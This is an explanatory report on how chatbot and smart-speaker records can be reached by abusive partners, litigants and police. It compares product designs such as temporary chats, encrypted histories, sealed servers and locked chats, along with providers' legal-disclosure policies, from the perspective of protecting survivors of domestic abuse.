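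These numbers are counts of people who raised a problem, and they don't measure how common it is. All the survivors were women. Only one said she still lived with her partner, so the study has little evidence from the people most likely to be sharing a tablet with an abuser. It also came out more than four years before ChatGPT.

Some abusers don't rely only on menus. In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) studied five online forums where would-be attackers discussed methods, including spyware, account break-ins and manipulation. Spyware that captures a phone's screen would also capture any chat shown on it, however carefully the provider protected its servers.

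Companies often overlook attackers in the user's own home when they design a product. In threat modelling, designers work out who might attack a system and how. Slupska and Tanczer (2021), in *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, applied it to a smart lock and looked for risks to the people in the house as well as to the lock. Slupska (2021), in *Security Through Care*, adapts four standard questions for this purpose. Designers ask what they are building, what can go wrong, what they can do about it, and whether their analysis was any good.

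A conventional threat model for a chatbot's memory might include a hacker stealing the saved notes. A designer thinking about partner violence would add that the chatbot may repeat them to whoever is holding the tablet. *Threat Me Right* (2025) explains that conventional models overlook this because an abuser can harm someone with a product while using it as its makers intended. The provider has no break-in to detect, because a husband reading his wife's chats on the family tablet looks the same on its servers as the wife reading them.

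### What a speaker can give away

A smart speaker is harder to protect than a phone because several people are supposed to use it. For *It’s the Equivalent of Feeling Like You’re in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed three survivors and 17 advocates (people who support survivors) in the United States. The participants described 39 instances of abuse through connected devices. In one, an abuser used a smart speaker to find out when his partner would be at the grocery store, then confronted her there. Another man, who had to stay away from the family home, still opened recordings from the Alexa device inside it and used the account to send deliveries there. He ended up facing many more charges of bail jumping.

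Of the 20 participants, 14 described hidden trackers such as Apple's AirTags, while only three described abusers who monitored data on devices such as speakers, televisions and routers. An abuser usually has easier ways to find out where someone is than checking her voice history. The sample was small and consisted mostly of white women in the Midwest.

The same research group looked for a wider range of methods on the web. For *Abuse Vectors* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023), they ran 25,000 Google searches, read 320 of the resulting pages and found 162 that discussed abuse through smart devices. They did not check whether each story was true, and they counted plausible methods that nobody had reported using. The study is therefore better evidence of what is possible than of what usually happens. For speakers, four of the methods matter most:

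- **Voice history.** One woman searched her Echo's command history for signs that her partner was unfaithful. Anyone who can open the account in the Alexa app can do the same.
- **Household accounts.** A speaker may be linked to both an Alexa account and an Amazon Household, which connects family members' accounts. Removing a partner from one can leave him in the other. One survivor in the interviews discovered a link when the abuser's contacts appeared on the speaker's screen.
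- **Remote listening.** Amazon's Drop In feature works like an intercom that answers by itself, so a caller can hear the room. The speaker chimes and flashes green, but someone in the next room may miss both. Fourteen of the pages warned about it.
- **Lists and calendars.** A man who put an Echo in a shared living room later learned that his roommates could get at his calendar and reminders through it.

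Drop In belongs on the list even though it doesn't open stored records, because a partner who uses it to overhear a phone call to a lawyer doesn't need the transcript.

A survivor who discovers that an abuser's account is linked to a device can't always remove it. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, covers difficulties disconnecting. Stephenson and colleagues interviewed a survivor who had separated from an abusive partner and wanted to remove his account from the doorbell camera. Amazon said it could not unlink the account without his password. That rule would stop a thief from taking over a stranger's doorbell, but in this case it protected the person who was spying.

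### Open chats and unwanted memories

In a survey that Pew Research Center (2026) published in June, about half of US adults said they used chatbots, including roughly one in four who did so daily, while about a third had a smart speaker.

Haupt (2026) reports in *The New Relationship Minefield* that people are discovering painful secrets by reading their partners' chats with AI assistants. In the English family case described earlier, one party apparently took secret screenshots of the other's prompts. Coercive control differs from one look at an open laptop because it is a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting that wears down someone's freedom. No published study appears to have measured how many abusers read their partners' chatbot histories, or how often violence followed.

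More than a few abusive partners probably get at assistant records, since a known password, an unlocked phone or a threat works as well on a chatbot as on email. Abusers often have access to their partner's phone as well as to shared devices, according to *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025). A chat history is also easier to search than hours of recordings.

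Synced history makes access even easier. If a woman stays signed in to ChatGPT on the family computer, her husband can use it to read the ChatGPT conversations she has on her phone.

After a separation, an abusive father can also get at the mother's assistant records if she signs in on a tablet that their child takes to his house. Freed and colleagues heard of at least ten cases in which abusers gave devices to children they shared with the survivor and regained access to the home through the devices. Because the father had a legal right to contact the child, the mother might not be allowed to take the device away.

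A chatbot's memory could expose a secret to someone who wasn't looking for it. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of memory. Saved memories are facts the user asked the chatbot to keep, which the user can view and delete one by one. Reference memories are inferences the system draws from past chats. Users can turn these off, but the study doesn't describe a way to view or delete individual ones.

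Suppose a man uses his wife's account to ask for weekend trip ideas, and ChatGPT suggests the city where she "is looking for a flat". The reply would be accurate and helpful if she had asked. The account identifies her, but an ordinary typed prompt doesn't prove who typed it.

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a chatbot giving away a survivor's plans this way. The nearest evidence, from a study of AI companions called *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), is much milder. People interviewed for the study liked it when a companion recalled something specific, but objected when it raised stale concerns or kept repeating personal details. They were complaining about replies they read themselves, but if an abusive partner reads the reply, one accurate detail is enough to give away the survivor's plans.

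### The advice itself can alert an abuser

Survivors have good reasons to ask a chatbot for help, since it answers at any hour and doesn't need an appointment. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, knew of only three clinics in the United States that specialise in abuse through technology. Torek (2025), of the American National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), mentions questions about restraining orders, shelters, custody and safety planning in *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted*. People who are not in danger use chatbots in similar ways, and *I'm Thinking of Ending Things* (Ungless and Sastry, 2026) explores their use during break-ups.

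Torek points out that a survivor may expect the same confidentiality from a chatbot that she would get from an advocate. US law bars federally funded victim services from sharing a survivor's identifying details without her written consent, but those rules generally don't apply to commercial chatbots. Chatbots built for survivors are not necessarily more private. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites a review of 36 such chatbots for domestic violence, 16 of which had no privacy policy.

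A survivor can also get into trouble by following the answer. Changing the password at once is the right response when a stranger breaks into an account, but if the intruder is her partner, he may notice the change and realize that she has found out. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, tested how often online help overlooks this problem. They drew 2,797 questions from a decade of posts to a Reddit forum about stalking, then examined web pages, Reddit replies and the answers of five chatbots, two of them built for survivors.

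In the sample checked by hand for accuracy, 19.6 percent of chatbot answers contained damaging guidance, compared with 17.3 percent of web pages and 13.3 percent of Reddit threads. All five chatbots gave some advice that ignored the risk of escalation. The differences are too small to show that a survivor should search the web instead of using a chatbot. But the findings suggest that survivors should check with someone who knows about abuse before following any advice to change, remove or reset something.

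Prakash and colleagues got worse results from older models. They put 193 questions about abuse to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Experts judged 81 percent of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60 percent lacked critical safety warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 several times, so their current models may do better. The test allowed no follow-up questions, which probably lowered the chatbots' scores. But the researchers' prompt stressed survivors' safety, and a frightened person might not think to do that. Some of the 114 survivors who then rated answers raised the same worry about escalation.

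### Planning to leave on a shared tablet

Suppose Hannah lives with Craig, who looks through her phone and their shared tablet most evenings. The tablet stays signed in to her ChatGPT account. On Tuesday, while he is at work, she asks ChatGPT how to leave with their daughter. She uploads a bank statement to see what she can afford and asks about flats near her sister in Denver. ChatGPT suggests a domestic violence hotline, which she calls from her phone. Then she deletes the chat and clears the tablet's browser history.

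| Trace | What Hannah's deletion does | How Craig might still find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chat | Removes it from her history on every device; OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days | He saw it first, or he notices that it has gone |
| The bank statement | May leave a copy in her file library | He opens the library |
| A saved memory about Denver | Leaves it until she deletes it separately | He reads the list of memories |
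| Inferences from past chats | May not remove them all; she can turn the feature off | A later reply mentions Denver, or he notices the changed setting |
| Browser history | Removes it from the tablet | The list is suddenly empty |
| The hotline call | Nothing, because the phone company has the record | The number appears on the family plan's bill |
| Screenshots or backups | Nothing | He already controls the copy |

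Craig can't open OpenAI's leftover copy from the tablet, so it is not much use to him. Deletion therefore protects Hannah fairly well if she finds all the pieces before he looks, but it doesn't help with anything he has already read.

A missing history can also put Hannah in danger. NNEDV's *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025) has a banner advising visitors whose devices may be monitored to consider clearing their browser history. That is sensible if a partner checks now and then, but Craig checks most evenings, and he would take an empty list on the family's tablet as a sign that somebody had hidden something. If Hannah deletes only the one chat and leaves the recipes and homework questions, the gap will be harder to spot. But if Craig has already read the chat on another device, its absence will confirm his suspicion.

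Changing the password could be more dangerous. Craig might see a security email in an inbox he reads, or find that the tablet no longer opens her account. About half of the participants Stephenson and colleagues interviewed said abusers might notice changes to a device. Many survivors therefore change nothing and live with the surveillance. One advocate described clients being careful about what they say and do at certain times, because "in some cases, it's life or death".

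Schneier's *Intimate Partner Threat* includes a similar warning that an abuser who expects digital access and suddenly loses it may become more violent or intrusive. If Hannah plans to leave on Saturday and locks Craig out on Tuesday, she will spend four days in the house with him while he knows something has changed. She may be safer changing the password after she has left, although a survivor whose partner is currently using the account to hurt her might decide differently. An advocate can help her decide when to change it.

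Deletion can also destroy evidence Hannah may need. If she told ChatGPT about one of Craig's threats the day after he made it, that message might later help her get a protective order. She may also have a legal duty to keep it once a custody case is likely. But leaving the only copy on the tablet is risky, because Craig could delete it. Nine survivors told Freed and colleagues that abusers had found and destroyed their evidence. One had kept a journal of the abuse on her device. Her abuser said the device needed an update, forced her to give him the password and erased the journal. Hannah could ask a lawyer or a trusted friend to keep a copy somewhere Craig can't reach.

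It would have been safer to keep the plan off the tablet from the start. She could use a friend's phone or a library computer, with a new account not linked to the family's email, and sign out afterwards. She could still use the tablet for recipes, so that Craig sees nothing unusual. When a client found an AirTag, an advocate in the interviews similarly advised her to keep it somewhere it wouldn't travel with her, so that the abuser would learn less without realising she had found it.

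A new phone would help more, and the professionals in New York said it was among the first things they recommended, but many of their clients couldn't afford one because the abuser controlled the money. Even the free precautions take time and concentration, and Slupska warns that digital self-defence guides can add "safety work" to the load of people who are already overburdened. Hannah has to remember the file library, the memory list and the phone bill while she packs for a child, whereas Craig only has to pick up the tablet.

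### How spying helps in court, and the reverse

Suppose Craig sees a chat titled "Custody if I move out first" on the tablet and remembers the date, but doesn't copy anything. Three months later, during the divorce, his lawyer asks for Hannah's ChatGPT conversations about custody from that week.

A demand for every chat Hannah has written might fail because it is too broad, but Craig's looks modest because he already knows which chat to ask for. If the judge allows it, Hannah has to produce a copy that shows no sign of his spying. If she has deleted the chat, his lawyer can ask her under oath whether it existed, and Craig will know if she lies. Torek notes that opponents often use digital evidence to attack a person's credibility, intent and fitness, and a chat title like this one could be used to attack all three.

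Nobody appears to have documented this whole sequence with chatbot records, but each step is ordinary. A request can be suspiciously precise, and Hannah's lawyer could ask how Craig knew which week mattered. If it turns out that he had been reading her account for months, a judge may see that as part of the abuse.

In June 2025 NNEDV and Torek were worried about the order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats. They were right that a lawsuit between two companies can override a survivor's choice to delete, but such an order doesn't let Craig read the chats. Hannah is in more immediate danger from what he has seen on the tablet than from what OpenAI has stored.

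An abuser can also get information through the court. The chats Hannah hands over may name her sister, the neighbourhood where she is looking for a flat and the friend who lent her a phone. Before she hands them over, her lawyer can ask the judge to let her black out details that would help Craig find her.

Survivors can use court process too. Jane Doe wanted OpenAI to preserve her ex-boyfriend's transcripts as evidence for her lawsuit, according to Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend*. Hannah might want Craig's chats for similar reasons. If he asked a chatbot how to track her phone, his history could be her best evidence. Abusers do look for technical help. Tabassum and colleagues excluded 242 questions from the stalking forum because they appeared to come from people with abusive intent.

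The tablet may become part of the dispute. One survivor in the interviews, who was living in the family home after a separation, wanted to put the smart light bulbs in their own name and was told the divorce court would have to settle it. If Craig bought the tablet, he may ask for it back, and Hannah's account could still be open when he gets it. Once she is somewhere safe, she should sign out of her accounts remotely if the services allow it. She should also talk to her lawyer before wiping the tablet, because it may hold the only copy of his threats.

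## Which product designs leave less to hand over or spy on?

No design protects a chat from everyone who might want it. A system that never lets the provider read or keep the text is the best protection against police who serve the provider with a warrant. It does much less against an opponent in a lawsuit, because a judge can order the user to hand over any copy she can open. Someone who picks up her unlocked phone can see whatever she can. A partner who shares the account can read the same history from his own device, unless no history is saved or it is locked with a PIN he doesn't know.

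### Deleting sooner

The simplest way to leave fewer records is to delete them sooner. If Hannah plans her move in a temporary ChatGPT chat, Craig won't find it in her history after she leaves the page. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, so a detective with a warrant could get the conversation on day 10 but should get nothing on day 40. Gemini's limit is 72 hours, a tenth as long.

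The chat loses this protection if Hannah saves it. According to OpenAI, it then becomes an ordinary chat, so ChatGPT may draw on it in later replies and put her uploaded files in the library. Even if she doesn't save it, her employer may be able to read it if she used a work account, because eligible Enterprise customers can retrieve temporary chats for 30 days through a compliance tool. Someone suing the employer could then request those chats.

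Short retention also protects users only while the provider is free to delete their chats. The 2025 order in the New York Times case required OpenAI to keep chats for months that it would otherwise have deleted, and any provider with readable chats on its servers could face a similar order.

### Keeping the work on the device

If the model runs on the user's own phone or laptop, the company that made the model never receives the conversations, so it has none to hand over in response to a warrant.

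Amazon used to offer part of this on a few Echo models in the United States, where owners could choose a setting that made the speaker turn speech into text itself and send Amazon only the text. Police with a warrant could still have obtained the text, but not the audio. Amazon withdrew the setting in March 2025, saying that its newer AI features needed the processing power of its cloud. Customers who tell Amazon not to save recordings now have to trust it to delete audio it has already received.

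Amazon's reason applies to chatbots too, since a phone can run a small model but not the most capable ones. Some of Apple's newest models run on the device, while others need a data centre, which handles the hardest tasks, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Someone with a good laptop can run a free, downloadable model and keep all their records on it, but the answers will be worse and the setup takes some skill.

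Local processing doesn't protect a history that the app saves on the laptop. Anyone who opens the app can read it, and an opponent in a civil lawsuit can demand the relevant parts from the owner.

### How Google stopped answering geofence warrants

Geofence warrants depended on a central store of Location History, which let Google search everyone's movements at once.

In December 2023 Google announced that it would keep users' location history, which it now calls Timeline, on their phones. Users could choose to back up a copy with Google that Google could not read. Google also cut the default deletion period from 18 months to three for people newly turning the service on. Once it completed the move in July 2025, Google no longer had a central collection to search in response to a geofence warrant.

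The change took away police's ability to start with a place and find strangers who had been there. Police can still get a warrant for a suspect's phone and read the Timeline on it. Google also closed the web version of Timeline, so a partner who knows only the password can no longer view it online, but a partner holding the unlocked phone can still open the map.

Chat providers could copy half of this fairly easily by keeping the history on the user's device and deleting their own copy. OpenAI has apparently started to do so in ChatGPT's desktop app. Fortune (2026) reported in August, citing OpenAI, that the app stores conversations on the user's computer unless the user chooses to store them in the cloud. OpenAI's general retention page still describes regular chats as saved to the account, so the local default may cover only some conversations.

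Processing is harder to keep private than storage. A phone can record where it has been without Google's help, but ChatGPT's largest models run on OpenAI's servers and need the text of the prompt to answer it. Moving the history to the user's computer therefore isn't enough. The provider also has to process the text without keeping a copy, and users need some reason to believe that it does so.

If a provider managed both, the gain would be similar to Google's. A reverse prompt warrant for everyone who asked whether a doctor can tell a fall from a push would return nothing, and police would not learn about the novelists and nurses who asked the same question.

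### A history only the user can open

Lumo, a chatbot from Proton, the Swiss company best known for encrypted email, shows how a provider can store chat history without being able to read it. Proton released Lumo 2.0 in June 2026, with memory and image tools, and says the same encryption covers conversations, files, memories and projects (IT Security Guru, 2026).

When a user sends a question to Lumo, Proton's AI assistant, her device encrypts it with a new key. The device then encrypts that key so that only the server running the model can decrypt it. Proton's other machines pass both along without reading them. The model server decrypts the question, writes a reply and encrypts the reply with the same key. Proton says the server then keeps no log of the question or the reply.

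Stored conversations use a second set of keys. The user's device encrypts each conversation with a separate key, a master key encrypts those keys, and the user's password ultimately unlocks the master key. Proton stores the encrypted conversations but can't read them. A detective with a warrant would get account data and the encrypted history.

The design is weakest while Proton's server is answering, because the server then has the question in plain text. The user has to trust Proton's word that the server doesn't keep it. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by letting the model work on text that stays encrypted throughout, but Proton says replies have taken more than a day in experiments.

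This design's protection depends on the password, so it doesn't help against a partner who knows it. Craig could sign in on his own laptop and read Hannah's whole history. She would be better off using Lumo as a guest, because it erases guest conversations when the session ends, according to Proton's support page.

A civil opponent doesn't need to break the encryption either. The landlord can ask his tenant for her relevant chats, which she can open. Encrypting a history mainly means that anyone who wants to read it has to get it from the user.

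### A sealed server that proves what it runs

Confidential computing tries to close the gap that Lumo leaves. The model runs in a part of the server that the hardware seals off, so even the company that owns the server should not be able to see inside it. Before the user's device sends anything, the server has to prove what software it is running, a step called attestation.

Meta uses this for Incognito Chat, which it launched in May 2026 for its assistant, Meta AI, on WhatsApp and in a separate app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) promises that "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations". The technical details are in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026. An exchange works roughly like this:

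1. The phone gets a credential that proves it is running the real WhatsApp app, without revealing whose phone it is.
2. It connects through a relay that another company runs, so Meta doesn't see its internet address.
3. Meta's system picks a sealed server without knowing who is asking. The server's AMD processor has measured the software as it started, and it signs a statement of the result.
4. The phone checks the signature. It also checks that Meta has entered the same software in a log that an outside company, Cloudflare, maintains. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
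5. The phone and the sealed server agree on a temporary key and use it to encrypt the question and the reply. The server stores neither of them.

Incognito Chat's server keeps nothing from the previous question, so the phone has to send the whole conversation again with each follow-up. According to AI Directory, the session ends when the user closes the app or locks the phone. This makes it useful against an abusive partner as well as police, because someone who hears their partner coming can end the session by pressing the lock button.

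Without the log, Meta could put altered software on its servers unnoticed. Meta says it will release the software to eligible researchers, though it keeps the models and their instructions private.

Web searches still let some information out. If a question needs current information, the model writes a search of up to 100 characters and sends it in plain text to Meta, which passes it to a search company. The model can send up to five searches per prompt. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, but a search for flats beside a particular school in Denver could identify Hannah to anyone who knew her plans. She can turn web search off beforehand or see the exact searches afterwards.

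WhatsApp also lets users export a report of what they sent for private processing, so that people can check Meta's claims. The reports are off by default, which is sensible because an export saved on a phone is one more record for a partner to find.

The proof covers only the software that the processor measured. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the WhatsApp system, and its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers never to trust unmeasured data. If an unmeasured settings file could change what the server does, the proof would still look valid even when the server was not working as intended. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reported that Meta's method for letting outsiders verify the system had faced scrutiny.

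The hardware has weaknesses too, and Meta admits to several. The memory on its Nvidia chips is not encrypted, and neither are the connections between chips when a model needs more than one. AMD doesn't promise to stop some attacks that infer secrets from traces a program leaves in shared parts of the processor. A detective with an ordinary warrant is unlikely to try to exploit these weaknesses, but a government with access to the data centre might.

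The checks in step 4 run inside the WhatsApp app, which Meta writes. If a court could make Meta ship a changed version, that version could bypass the sealed server by copying the question before the phone encrypted it. No court is publicly known to have ordered this for an AI chat.

Apple has run a similar system since 2024. *Private Cloud Compute* requires that no data from a request remain after the reply, even in logs, and that Apple's staff never see that data. In June 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, with Nvidia and Intel chips. For parts that could leak users' data, Apple requires proof from at least two independent hardware makers, so one compromised supplier should not be enough to expose that data. Meta, by contrast, does not plan for attacks that involve collusion with its hardware vendors. Apple's version on Google's machines started without its full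 protections, which Apple said it would phase in over a summer preview.

Confer, a chatbot from Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, combines a sealed server with a key that the user's device creates and stores. People with the technical knowledge can also check the code Confer runs, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. A user on Proton's feedback site has asked the company to adopt Confer's approach for Lumo. The request, *Implement TEE-Based Confidential Computing for Lumo Inference*, complains that users now depend on Proton's promise not to look.

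If a sealed server works as described, a subpoena to the provider would yield no conversation. But the user can receive a subpoena too, and if she took a screenshot or copied the reply into an email, she may have to produce it. Supporters sometimes overstate the protection. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, for example, asserts that users' queries can't be "compelled by a subpoena".

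### What the largest providers offer now

OpenAI has talked about encryption for more than a year. In August 2025, Altman said the company was "very serious" about adding it, probably to temporary chats first, but had no timeline, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). During the dispute over the 20 million conversations, OpenAI added encryption on users' own devices to its long-term roadmap, so that not even the company could read their messages.

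*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 25, 2026, Altman announced a trial of Private Inference, which processes prompts on sealed hardware. The trial is starting with a small group of business customers, and the woman with the lease doesn't appear to have any equivalent.

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have studied the same technology in the *Confidential Inference Paper*, but ordinary Claude chats still follow the retention periods on Anthropic's help pages. Google Cloud sells developers tools that keep prompts encrypted until they reach a sealed server, but Google still stores ordinary Gemini chats. Amazon has changed the Echo in a way that leaves more data exposed.

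These companies have the technical ability to offer more. OpenAI and Google are already building or selling sealed processing for business customers, and Meta offers it to consumers for free. The extra computing may cost something, but *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) presents sealed processing as a fast alternative to older privacy methods, which either made answers worse or took several orders of magnitude longer. The bigger obstacle is probably what providers would lose if they couldn't read the chats.

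### Designs for a shared home

None of this encryption helps much when two people use the same tablet. Households need features that keep each person's records separate, and these can be much simpler than encryption.

A **voice profile** lets a smart speaker recognise who is talking, but it protects privacy only if it also controls who can read the record. Google may store requests from an unrecognised voice in the account of the speaker's owner. If a woman has a bad cold and her husband's speaker doesn't recognise her, her question about divorce lawyers could appear in his history. Discarding the record of any unrecognised voice would be safer, although some parents would object because they want to see what their children's friends have been asking.

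**Locked chats.** On October 20, 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a feature that hides chosen conversations from the history, pinned chats and search. The user opens them with a PIN. The feature is available on every plan from Free to Enterprise (McNeal, 2026, *ChatGPT's latest feature will keep your chats shielded from prying eyes*). Locking a chat doesn't change how OpenAI stores it or uses it for training (Tronco, 2026, *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*), so a detective or a landlord can get it the same way as any other chat.

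It could still help Hannah, because Craig would no longer see a chat called "Custody if I move out first". But if he discovers that she has locked chats, he may demand the PIN, so the feature suits someone with a nosy partner better than someone with a violent one. A fingerprint lock could be worse than a PIN if their shared tablet already accepts his fingerprint.

**Separate memories.** Hiding a chat achieves little if the chatbot repeats its contents in other chats. In August 2026, before OpenAI launched locked chats, Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) reported signs that memories from locked chats might be available only in other locked chats. The released version does not appear to include that limit. Without it, Craig could ask for weekend trip ideas and get an answer shaped by a chat he can't open.

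OpenAI says ChatGPT may also list sources under a reply, including the past chat or saved memory it drew on. This helps a user who wants to know why ChatGPT mentioned Denver, but it could lead Craig straight to Hannah's conversation. She can choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but leaves the original chat or memory in place. Keeping family, health and legal subjects in separate memories would protect her better. It would also make ChatGPT less useful, because it couldn't take her budget into account when she asked about a holiday.

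**Session lists.** A list of the devices signed in to an account would show Hannah that Craig's laptop is signed in. It wouldn't reveal that he reads her records on the shared tablet, since she would expect to see the tablet on the list. Craig could also read the list himself, and an unfamiliar computer in Denver could reveal that Hannah had signed in from there. A provider could reduce this risk by showing the full list only after the user enters a PIN.

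A provider could avoid tipping Craig off by letting Hannah sign out his laptop without sending a security alert, and by making the sign-out look routine. It could also let her schedule the sign-out for Saturday night, after she has gone.

A controlling partner could use the same feature to remove her quietly. The provider can't easily tell which of them is the rightful user, particularly if he opened the account or pays for it. As a compromise, the provider could make removal quiet but reversible for a while, and notify a contact the user chose in advance. An abuser with years to prepare might have chosen that contact himself, so this would help only some survivors.

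OpenAI's optional Advanced Account Security can also either protect Hannah or lock her out. It turns off account recovery by email, so a partner who reads her inbox can't use it to get in. She has recovery keys instead, and if she thinks somebody else has them, she can replace them, which makes the old ones useless. But a valid key unlocks the account only after 48 hours, and OpenAI warns that its support staff can't reset the password. If Craig set up the account and kept the keys, Hannah might have nobody to ask for help.

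### How the designs compare

The table assumes that each design works as its maker describes and that the user has made no copies other than those mentioned in the cell. With every design, the provider may still hold account data, such as a name and payment details.

| Design | Detective with a warrant to the provider | Civil opponent | Person holding the unlocked device | Partner who shares the account |
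| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary chat | The chat, until the provider deletes it | Little, unless the user saved it | The chat while it is open | Nothing in the history |
| Model on the device | Nothing | Whatever the user kept | Whatever the app saved | Nothing, unless the app syncs |
| History under the user's key (Lumo) | An unreadable history | Whatever the user can open | The history, if the app is open | The history, with the password |
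| Sealed server that saves nothing (Meta's Incognito Chat) | No conversation; perhaps web searches without a name | Only copies the user made | The chat while it is open | Nothing after it closes |
| Locked chat (ChatGPT) | The whole chat | The relevant parts | Nothing without the PIN | Nothing without the PIN |

Incognito Chat does best in the table, mainly because it saves nothing. A user who wants to return to a conversation next week has to accept weaker protection. Lumo and ChatGPT's locked chats both keep a history, but they protect it from different people. A provider could combine the two protections by encrypting the history with a key that depends on a separate PIN, which would suit Hannah better than either product alone.

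The detective's column probably gets more attention than it deserves. In many of the court cases the Washington Post found, the chats came from someone's own device, so encryption on the provider's servers would have changed nothing. Such encryption would make the most difference in investigations like the one in Maine, where agents had a prompt and wanted to find the account it came from.

### What the protection costs

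If Darren Zhou had typed his plans to harm his ex-girlfriend into a chatbot whose maker couldn't read them, the company would have had nothing to report to the FBI. A company that can't see uploads also can't report child sexual abuse material, as OpenAI does now. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* also asks who can scrutinise an AI system when its maker can't see the questions.

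A sealed chatbot can still refuse to help. Meta's Incognito Chat declines or redirects some questions, according to Quartz (2026). Meta's system allows for software inside the sealed servers that classifies what people type, and it hides the size of the resulting traffic so that the company can't guess the outcome. The software could therefore stop the chatbot from drafting a threat, but Meta could not warn the intended target.

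In the summary of his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues that encryption and sealed hardware can protect users and also support strong safeguards against misuse. This is persuasive for refusals, which can happen inside the sealed server, but warning the police requires some of the conversation to leave the server. OpenAI's roadmap pairs encryption with automated detection of dangerous chats. If that software passes the worst chats to human reviewers, they become readable records that police can demand, as do any harmless chats flagged by mistake, such as plots for thrillers.

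Victims would lose evidence as well. If Jane Doe's ex-boyfriend and the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a sealed server that saved nothing, the provider would have had no chat logs to give Doe or the victims' families. Providers would also benefit, since the missing logs would have recorded their chatbots' mistakes.

Defendants have the same problem. In the staircase case, the wife's questions about dizziness are gone if she asked them in an incognito chat. If she used Lumo, they still exist, but after her death the defendant would need her password or a device with the history already open. Encryption is less of an obstacle to getting evidence than deletion while the user is alive and willing to help. Hannah could open her own history and give her lawyer the message about Craig's threat.

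People also lose histories they wanted to keep. Tronco warns that someone who forgets the PIN for her locked ChatGPT chats could erase them for good. A history kept only on a phone disappears if the phone is lost or destroyed. A backup prevents that but creates another copy, which is safe from the provider only if the user holds the key, and she can lose the key too.

A court can still order a provider to start keeping data, and some designs would withstand such an order better than others. In 2021 Proton complied with a Swiss order to begin logging the internet address of a French climate activist who used its email service. The order did not let anyone read his encrypted emails. With Lumo, a court could in principle also order the model server to save a particular user's questions as they arrive, because the server has them in plain text. With Meta's system, new software that saved questions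 would have to appear in the outside log before users' phones would accept it, so the change would be hard to hide or to aim at one person. In both cases the order would capture only later conversations. With temporary chats on an ordinary server, it could also capture any earlier chats the provider had not yet deleted.

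## Which laws and company policies could limit forced access?

Police in the United States probably need a warrant to read someone's chats, but that protection rests on a Supreme Court decision about phone location data and a 1986 law that may not cover chatbots. A statute that explicitly covered chatbot conversations could remove the doubt, but it wouldn't stop an abusive partner who knows the password or help a defendant who needs someone else's chats. Those problems need separate rules, and until legislators write them, users depend heavily on providers' promises.

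### What providers promise

OpenAI requires a warrant before it releases content, but some of its competitors' rules are less clear. xAI, whose page for police now calls it SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), says it requires "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". It sets no higher standard for content, and Pfefferkorn calls the wording ambiguous. Anthropic's policy has a similar gap, as it asks for valid legal process and gives a subpoena and a warrant as examples. Neither company is publicly known to have released chats in response to a subpoena alone, and the FBI used a warrant to get Simon Tuck's Grok prompts.

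Amazon's rule is spread across several documents. Amazon (2016) said it did not hand over content in response to subpoenas, and Ring, its doorbell company, has the same rule today. AWS, its cloud business, calls a warrant "the standard we follow" for the content of customers' communications.

| Provider | Content for US police | Notice to the user | Emergencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Warrant or equivalent | Before disclosure, with exceptions | May disclose if someone's life or physical safety is in danger |
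| Google | Warrant in criminal cases | Email before disclosure, with exceptions | Similar |
| Anthropic | "Valid legal process" | Yes, with exceptions, but no promise that it comes first | Similar, if the harm may be imminent |
| Amazon | Warrant | Before disclosing content, with exceptions | Similar, if the danger is imminent |
| xAI | Subpoena, court order or warrant | No promise | No stated rule |

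Notifying users of a demand for their records gives them a chance to ask a judge to block it before anyone reads the records. Amazon's exceptions to notifying users include a "clear indication of illegal conduct" involving its products, so it might not notify a man whom police suspect of stalking his wife through an Echo.

Google broke its promise of advance notice to a doctoral student, Amandla Thomas-Johnson, according to EFF, which represents him. US immigration authorities sent Google a subpoena for his name, address and other account data in April 2025. They asked Google not to tell him, but no court had ordered secrecy. Google complied on May 8 and told him later that day. Google's outside lawyer told EFF that the company sometimes does this when a government deadline has passed, and calls it "simultaneous notice". EFF believes Thomas-Johnson would have defeated the subpoena, but he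 had no chance to challenge it before Google disclosed his data. EFF has asked the attorneys general of California and New York to investigate.

Notice can also reach the wrong person. If Craig reads Hannah's email, he will see Google's message about a request for her records. If police want Craig's own chats because he has threatened her, notice will warn him. In these cases, police should ask a judge to delay the notice.

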